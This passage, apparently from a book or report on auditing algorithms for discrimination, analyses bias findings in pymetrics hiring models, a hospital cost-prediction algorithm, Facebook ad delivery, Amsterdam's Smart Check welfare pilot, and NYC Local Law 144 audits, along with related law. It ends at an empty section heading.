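Across 772 positions, z could exceed 1.96 dozens of times by chance alone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about four of the 82 might be false positives. The uncorrected count is still useful because, as the researchers point out, a regulator may investigate a single employer, and an employer with one position has only one result to explain.

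The correction doesn't account for the error introduced by how the comparison group is chosen. The z-test assumes that the auditor chose this group in advance, but here it is whichever group had the highest rate. The highest of several rates is partly due to chance, and this effect grows with the number of groups, as with Morla and colleagues' spread of scores across six names.

Pymetrics recommended 53.0% of applications from Black women and 52.5% of applications from all Black applicants. Yet Black women had a lower average impact ratio, 0.803 compared with 0.839. This is probably because their rate was compared with the highest rate among eight combinations of race and gender, rather than the highest among four racial groups.

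This kind of luck cannot explain the main finding, though. Hispanic applicants were about as scarce in the records as Black applicants, but the same procedure found adverse impact on them in only 0.8% of positions. If noise and the choice of comparison group produced most of the flags, the two groups should have been flagged in a similar share of positions. Gender gaps were also rare, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

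### Missing information about race

Only 40% of applicants in the records had stated their race. Each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask, and applicants may decline to answer. Pymetrics had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its survey, so an audit of a system in use may have far less information than the developer expects.

The 10.6% is therefore a share of the 772 positions that had enough data. The 82 positions that failed the test are 4.7% of all 1,746, but nobody knows how many of the 974 without enough data would have failed. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm because they could not count applicants who did not state their race, or positions where too few applicants did.

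That is probably right for the number of people affected, but it is less certain for the size of the gaps, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Suppose a model would recommend 55% of both Black and white applicants. If 40% of the Black applicants it recommends and 50% of those it rejects state their race, the recorded selection rate for Black applicants will be 49%. If recommended and rejected white applicants state their race equally often, the recorded ratio of Black to white selection rates will be 0.90, even though the true ratio is 1. For the recorded ratio to fall to 0.8, rejected Black applicants would have to state their race about 1.6 times as often as recommended ones. A difference that large seems unlikely, since applicants normally give this information before they learn the result.

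Auditors sometimes guess race from names or addresses when it is missing. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not try to estimate the missing data. They also used American racial categories, although many applicants lived elsewhere. London was the most common city in the data, and some applicants may not have identified with any of the options.

### Rejection by every employer

Because one vendor screened for many employers, the records also show whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is not recommended for any position they applied to. Some people would be rejected everywhere even if every employer decided independently, so the researchers compare the actual rate with the rate expected under independence. They calculate the expected rate by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied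 to. If two positions each reject half of their applicants, independent decisions would reject a quarter of the people who apply to both from both positions, whereas two copies of one model would reject the same half from both.

Pymetrics did not recommend about 42% of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and decisions were independent, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. For ten positions, the same simplified calculation gives 0.02%, compared with an actual 4%, though that 4% is only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's real rejection rate, and the actual rate exceeded it at every number of applications.

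Such repetition is likely because Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models were used for positions at more than one company. During that time, an applicant who scored poorly under one model could not replay the games before being assessed by another.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed the applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, and found that rejections closely matched the baseline. They take this to suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters working independently might still turn down the same weak candidates.

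A simulation addresses part of this objection. Pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52, so none was unsuitable for all jobs by the company's own standard. When the researchers limited each applicant to positions resembling those the applicant had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A person from a disadvantaged group may thus meet the same obstacle repeatedly, although systemic rejection can happen to anyone and is not itself a measure of discrimination.

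### What the recommendations leave unknown

The pymetrics records don't show how well anyone did the job, so auditors cannot calculate true or false positive rates, or tell whether a model measured anything the job required. The 82 positions are candidates for investigation, but the screening for some of them may have been lawful because the games were related to the job.

The records also don't include employers' hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is reasonable for most positions, but clients used the scores in different ways, and some divided the recommended applicants into further tiers. Recruiters could also have narrowed or widened a gap at the interview stage.

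The cause of the gaps is also unknown. Each model learned to favour people whose play resembled that of current employees, so if an employer had few Black employees, its model could have reproduced that imbalance through the games. The models might instead have detected real differences in relevant skills. A paired test would not show which explanation is correct, because the models scored only game results, so changing an applicant's name would not change the score.

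Testing before deployment may have missed the gaps because the test set came from pymetrics' general database, while the people who apply for one finance job in one city may play the games quite differently. A model that barely passed, with a ratio of 0.81, could fail after only a small change in the population. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics also retested its models on real applicants after deployment, but their audit did not cover that step. It is unclear why the retesting did not prevent the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found.

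Without a comparison with other methods of hiring, the records cannot show that the models made matters worse. Stanford HAI's summary says that these tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the paper. The paper reports adverse impact but says its authors cannot tell whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the same need. (The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position. That is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 31%.)

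An employer can try to explain a gap by comparing only people with similar qualifications. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that the choice of qualifications may determine whether a gap remains. A pay gap between men and women might disappear after an analyst adjusts for performance reviews, but the reviews themselves could be biased. Some qualifications may also be proxies for race, and adjusting for them can hide a system's direct use of race.

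### Records that include what happened later

Some organisations do learn whether a decision was right. A bank, for example, finds out which borrowers repay. An auditor can then run an outcome test, which compares default rates between groups of approved borrowers. If approved women default less often than approved men, the bank may have set a higher bar for women, but the difference alone does not prove it.

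That conclusion may be wrong. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Among approved women, half have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 15%, so 10% default. Among approved men, a quarter have a risk of 5% and the rest 15%, so 12.5% default. The bank used the same cut-off for both groups, but a larger share of the approved women were far below it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. To compare cut-offs, an auditor needs information about people close to them, which the list of approved loans doesn't provide.

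The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as the welfare office never learns about errors in claims it didn't investigate. The bank could find out by approving a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that organisations rarely do this, partly because such experiments raise ethical concerns.

The difficulty disappears when software automates a judgement that people can check. The same chapter describes a 2016 study of langid.py, a widely used program that identifies a text's language. The program classified 13.2% of tweets in African American English as something other than English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in English more typical of white users. The testers knew the right answer for every tweet, so they could compare error rates directly.

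### Health costs in place of health needs

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known outcome audit in medicine, a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study had unusually complete records. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs from insurance claims, on the assumption that patients who cost more were sicker. It did not use race. One large hospital automatically enrolled patients whose scores were in the top 3%.

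Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores, costs and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at that hospital to compare patients with the same score. Costs were similar for both groups, so the algorithm predicted costs well, as its developers had intended. But Black patients were sicker. At the score for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

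The bias arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, likely in part because of unequal access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white one to reach the same predicted cost. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84%.

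More cost data would not have helped, because the algorithm would still have been predicting the wrong thing even if every recorded cost was correct. The auditors could also identify a cause, which the pymetrics records did not allow, because they had a separate measure of health, which the programme was meant to address. An auditor with only scores and costs would have found nothing wrong. But a count of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of health, and if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the study measured.

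### Testing advertising systems from outside

Pymetrics and the hospital both gave researchers access to their records. Researchers can test advertising platforms without such cooperation, because anyone can buy an advertisement and the platform reports who saw it. In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted it at both men and women.

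More than 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach younger women, so a system set to maximize views on a fixed budget buys the cheaper views, which are mostly of men. Competition between advertisers produces this result even without prejudice in the training examples, much as the location of rival shops produced the Staples price gap.

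Later work found that an advertisement's content also affects who sees it. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, also in 2019, bought several job advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience. Their advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience about 85% female. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers built audiences from voter records that state race and arranged them so that a viewer's region indicated it. About 75% of those who saw their advertisements for taxi jobs were Black.

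A platform could answer that it was only matching jobs to people likely to be qualified or interested. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed a test to separate qualifications from other causes. They paired advertisements for jobs that need the same skills but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

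Because the two advertisements ran at the same time, with the same budget and audience, competition from other advertisers also affected both about equally. The remaining difference on Facebook therefore points to the platform's own predictions about who would respond. In 2024, Imana and colleagues applied the same idea to education and found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed advertisements for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than comparable advertisements for public universities. These tests can show that delivery is skewed, but outsiders see only the totals that a platform chooses to report, and they cannot tell how many people missed a job or chose a worse college because of the skew.

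## A field trial in Amsterdam of a model corrected for bias in training

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, found that it was biased, corrected it by reweighting the training examples, and tried the corrected version on real applicants. Officials shared the models and test results with journalists, so results are available for the same system before the correction, after it and in live use. The pymetrics records do not cover all three stages.

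Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to an investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may stop during an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain errors. The fullest account of the project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

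The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to let people see how each input affects a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected trait, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients. The council still opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

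The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in these data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

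### Four ways to judge one model

The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

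Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants. If not being flagged counts as the favourable decision, the impact ratio is 46.96 ÷ 65.42, or about 0.72.

Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group whose applications did not deserve investigation, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Investigators therefore judged 47% and 60% to be worth investigating. Because these rates are so far apart, no usable but imperfect model could have equalised every measure. Such high rates also suggest that the figures describe cases like those in the training data rather than ordinary applicants.

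The city chose to equalise the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden, which each group should bear in proportion to its size. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because it requires checks only on flagged applications.

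However, the chosen measure is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, a smaller share than among Dutch applicants, so their false positive rate (the share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged) would still have been higher, at 34% compared with 26%.

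### The first test and the caseworkers' own bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

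The city had tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals needlessly.

The way the city gathered its training data could explain this mirror image. If errors are equally common in both groups but caseworkers refer Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, a larger share of the Dutch applicants investigated will turn out to be blameless. A model trained only on investigations will then associate signs of being Dutch with lower risk and flag too many non-Dutch applicants. Neither the city nor the reporters tested this explanation. The rates of 47% and 60% are consistent with it, but also with a real difference between the groups or with investigators judging non-Dutch applicants more harshly.

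### Reweighting the examples

The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past investigation counted in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The joint balancing formula described earlier produces weights of this kind. Here it is applied to 1,000 invented cases, 600 of them Western, with rates like those above:

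| Case | Number | Number if nationality and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 282 | 313 | 1.11 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 318 | 287 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 209 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 191 | 1.20 |

Each weight is the third column divided by the second. After weighting, 52% of both groups count as investigation-worthy.

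Smart Check did not take nationality as an input, so the correction could only act through the other inputs. For example, if non-Western applicants tend to have more registered addresses, part of the original link between addresses and the label came from nationality. Weighting removes that part, so the retrained model relies less on addresses. This changes the score of everyone who has moved often, whatever their nationality.

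The correction achieved its main aim of giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

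Other gaps remained or grew. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged because the developers had not tried to correct for sex. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

Full-time parents also fared worse. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for them than for people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not know this because it had not compared applicants with and without children in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that reweighting by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of women with a migration background, or of such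 women in particular postcodes.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show how the method can move errors between groups without a visible change in the overall results. They simulated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. In one combination, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition the model was meant to detect, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting roughly halved the gap in flag rates, partly because the model missed more of the minority's real cases (36.8% instead of 30.7%). Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

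In medicine, the missed cases are the harm. In a welfare investigation the harm is the flag, so the same shift relieves the group with the higher recorded rate and places more suspicion on the other. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, Ionescu and colleagues give the size of the shift in a group's log odds as

log odds of the overall rate − log odds of the group's own rate

With the invented figures above, this adjustment is +0.21 for Western applicants and −0.32 for non-Western ones. A score of 0.56 would become 0.61 for a Western applicant and 0.48 for a non-Western one. Smart Check did not take nationality as an input, so it could not make this adjustment directly. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that corrections affect groups less predictably in such cases.

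### The live pilot

The city tried the corrected model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the Algorithm Register gives April to July. Smart Check made only the first selection. An employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, reversing both original biases. It also led to more investigations than before, though the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

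Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to refine it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice to accept bias. Nobody can say whether the caseworkers would have been fairer than the corrected model during the trial because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced their screening. The city could have compared the two by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers.

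### Possible reasons for the reversal

Chance is the simplest explanation, and it is plausible with only 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women (22% more), the z statistic used in outcome audits would be about 1.4, which chance easily produces. With the same split, wrongly flagging 20% of men and 24.4% of women would give a z of about 2.1, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common wrong flags were, which the 22% figure alone does not show.

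Subjective labels could produce the reversal even if the model behaved consistently. A flag counts as wrong only when an employee decides the application did not deserve investigation. Suppose the model flags 20% of men and 20% of women, and employees clear half of the flagged men but 61% of the flagged women. The false positive shares are then 10% and 12.2%. The women may have made fewer errors, or the employees may have been more lenient towards them. The pilot's pattern matched the one the city had found among its caseworkers, as would be expected if employees were more lenient towards women. But the first test also relied on human judgement and found the opposite pattern, so leniency explains the reversal only if the people checking the flags applied different standards in the two periods. Having two employees independently judge the same applications, without seeing names or nationalities,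 would have helped to settle the question.

The applicants may also have changed. The first test covered 11 months, and the pilot covered only three, over a year later. Neither population resembled the training data, which contained only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Weights that balance the groups among those people won't necessarily balance them among everyone who applies. The lending model's impact ratio similarly changed from one city to another.

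Lighthouse Reports believes that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and that applications that deserved it and those that didn't each looked the same as in training. The odds implied by every score would then be about 13 times too high. A score of 0.56 would mean a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only applications with at least an even chance. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the share that deserved investigation could be quite different.

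A low threshold explains the reversal less well. It adds wrong flags in every group, and would change which group has more of them only if the groups' scores were distributed differently. For example, many Dutch applicants might have scored just above 0.56 while non-Dutch applicants' scores were more spread out. Lighthouse Reports also treats the bias as a separate problem from the number of flags, and a harder one.

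Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal for nationality by correcting the model more than the live population required. It does not explain the reversal for sex well, because men were still at a disadvantage in the tests after reweighting. That reversal must have come mainly from chance, the applicants, or the people checking the flags. If both reversals had a single cause, it was probably one of these three.

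### What the released data can settle

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so reporters sent tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as, to the organisation's knowledge, the first arrangement of its kind. The totals show how many decisions were right and wrong by sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits, for the training and test data, the first trial and the pilot.

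These counts are enough to calculate whether chance could easily explain each gap and to compare groups on any of the four measures. Working out what a higher threshold would have done requires individual scores. The counts also can't be used to test de Zwart's concern about women with a migration background, because the totals for sex and citizenship are separate. Nor can any recount show whether the employees' judgements were right.

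The most useful comparison would be to run the original and corrected models on the same pilot applications. If both wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, reweighting could not be the main cause. But the original model would flag some people the corrected model did not, and employees mainly investigated those the corrected model had flagged, so the outcomes for the others would be less reliable.

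There are also doubts about the counts. When officials reran parts of their analysis for the reporters, they could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found the overall results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them. Still, a small gap that depends on this data deserves less confidence than the near doubling of wrong flags for non-Western applicants in the first test.

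### Rotterdam and the French benefits agency

Amsterdam's failure is unusually visible because the city looked for it. Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the model's 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city's code contained a script to check whether any sex, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented among the 10% ranked riskiest, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. The city also said it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove, so it evidently did some testing later.

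Braun and colleagues ran a version of a paired test. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. The model gave higher scores to women, and also to parents and young people. But the city did not release outcomes by group, so the reporters could not calculate how often the model was wrong about each group.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, trained its models on households it had chosen at random for investigation. This made its training data better than Amsterdam's in one important respect, because the examples did not depend on whom caseworkers already suspected. But according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, CNAF's director confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias, though it had been scoring people since 2010.

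Using code that the agency disclosed for its 2014–2020 model, reporters calculated scores for typical households. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, above the cut-off of about 0.6. CNAF replied that it used its inputs "without discriminatory intent". Random selection removes one source of bias from the training examples, but it doesn't stop a model from giving disabled people higher scores. The reporters had no outcomes by group, so they could not tell whether disabled people made more errors. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, January 2026) reported that 25 organisations were challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on data protection and discrimination grounds.

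## Audits required by law and how long their results stay valid

Amsterdam tested Smart Check voluntarily, but New York City requires audits of hiring tools by law. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring systems.

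### What New York City's auditors calculate

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that accepts or rejects applicants to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for 23 groups: both sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer must publish a summary on its website, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

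The scoring rate can differ greatly from what happens to applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio for scoring is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

The law also sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, says that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

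Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has just bought a tool has no records of its own, and a small one may have too few for a meaningful test. In the rule's example, an employment agency's six months of records are insufficient. An employer can rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. However, the employers in the pool do not have to be hiring for similar jobs, and the rule sets no minimum for how much of the data must come from the employer that publishes the audit. Pooled figures can hide severe gaps in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

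If there are too few historical records, an auditor can use test data instead. The department sets no standard for creating test data, but it forbids auditors from guessing an applicant's missing race or sex.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether an auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The two audits could give quite different results if recruiters often overrule the tool.

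### What employers published

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions from other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. They have a reason to decide that their tools don't, since publishing a poor impact ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence.

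For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

This does not mean that half of the tools were biased. An earlier analysis of 13 reports found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some groups are also tiny. In the rule's first worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. (The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does.)

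Missing information is a bigger problem, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are of unknown race, and a group has n known members of whom s were successful, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the rule's first example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If race is unknown for all 250, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Both limits assume that all 250 are Black, with all of them rejected at the lower limit and all selected at the upper.

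Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. That share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, this would add about 38 Black applicants, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. These figures are limits rather than estimates, but they show that a reported ratio of 0.84 doesn't rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

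In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. One audit used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit is much evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also found apparently identical results in reports from different employers, possibly because of pooling.

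Official enforcement caught few problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, and staff there misdirected 75% of them. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively under its new commissioner, who previously worked at the Federal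 Trade Commission.

Even perfect compliance would leave out some kinds of discrimination. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their developers to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose. The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio, and most developers of hiring systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

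Developers must also monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime after release. Under the 2024 text, these obligations were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

California gives employers an incentive to test but does not require an annual audit. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An old test therefore counts for less, though the regulations set no age limit.

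### The American dispute over disparate impact

Federal agencies, by contrast, have cut back disparate-impact rules and enforcement since Executive Order 14281. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's June 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind its hiring guidelines, both mentioned earlier, continue this policy. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits against employers under Title VII. Withdrawing the federal guidelines would also leave Local Law 144's audits in place, because the law itself requires them and the city's rule defines the impact ratio directly.

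*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) summarises the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular policy causes a substantial difference between groups. The employer can then challenge the statistics or show that the policy serves a business need. Even if the policy serves such a need, the employer is liable if another practice would meet it with less discrimination.

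Opponents argue that this liability causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had acted on the basis of race without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because employers must look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. The executive order similarly argues that the law pressures employers to balance their workforces by race.

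Supporters reply that an employer can exclude a group without mentioning it or intending to. In Griggs, the employer required a high school diploma and test scores that disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate, and it did not show that either was related to the job. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing law in 2015, partly because they can expose disguised or unconscious prejudice. The decision also required plaintiffs to show a robust causal link between a policy and a disparity, to protect defendants from liability for differences they did not create.

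The opponents' argument is strongest when an employer changes the results after seeing who passed. It is weaker when a developer compares several models before anyone applies and picks one that predicts equally well with a smaller gap between racial groups, because every applicant then faces the same rule. But the developer still considers race when choosing the model, so people who oppose any consideration of race will still object. Without disparate-impact liability, a developer would have less reason to look for such a model.

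### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, the court allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the case also tests whether AI vendors can face discrimination claims under state law.

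If the case reaches a full exchange of evidence, Mobley's lawyers could seek Workday's internal bias tests and its recommendations for applicants of different ages. New York's audits would help little with the age claim because the city does not require them to report results by age. Workday's records might not include age either, and estimating it from graduation dates would introduce errors.

The lawyers could also ask to run paired tests on the tools, changing only one detail, such as a graduation year. These tests could show whether the tools respond to signs of age, but the disparate-impact claim depends on what happened to real applicants. Employers may have set up the tools differently, and if so, both sides are likely to argue over whether to pool the records of Workday's customers.

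### When the audited model changes

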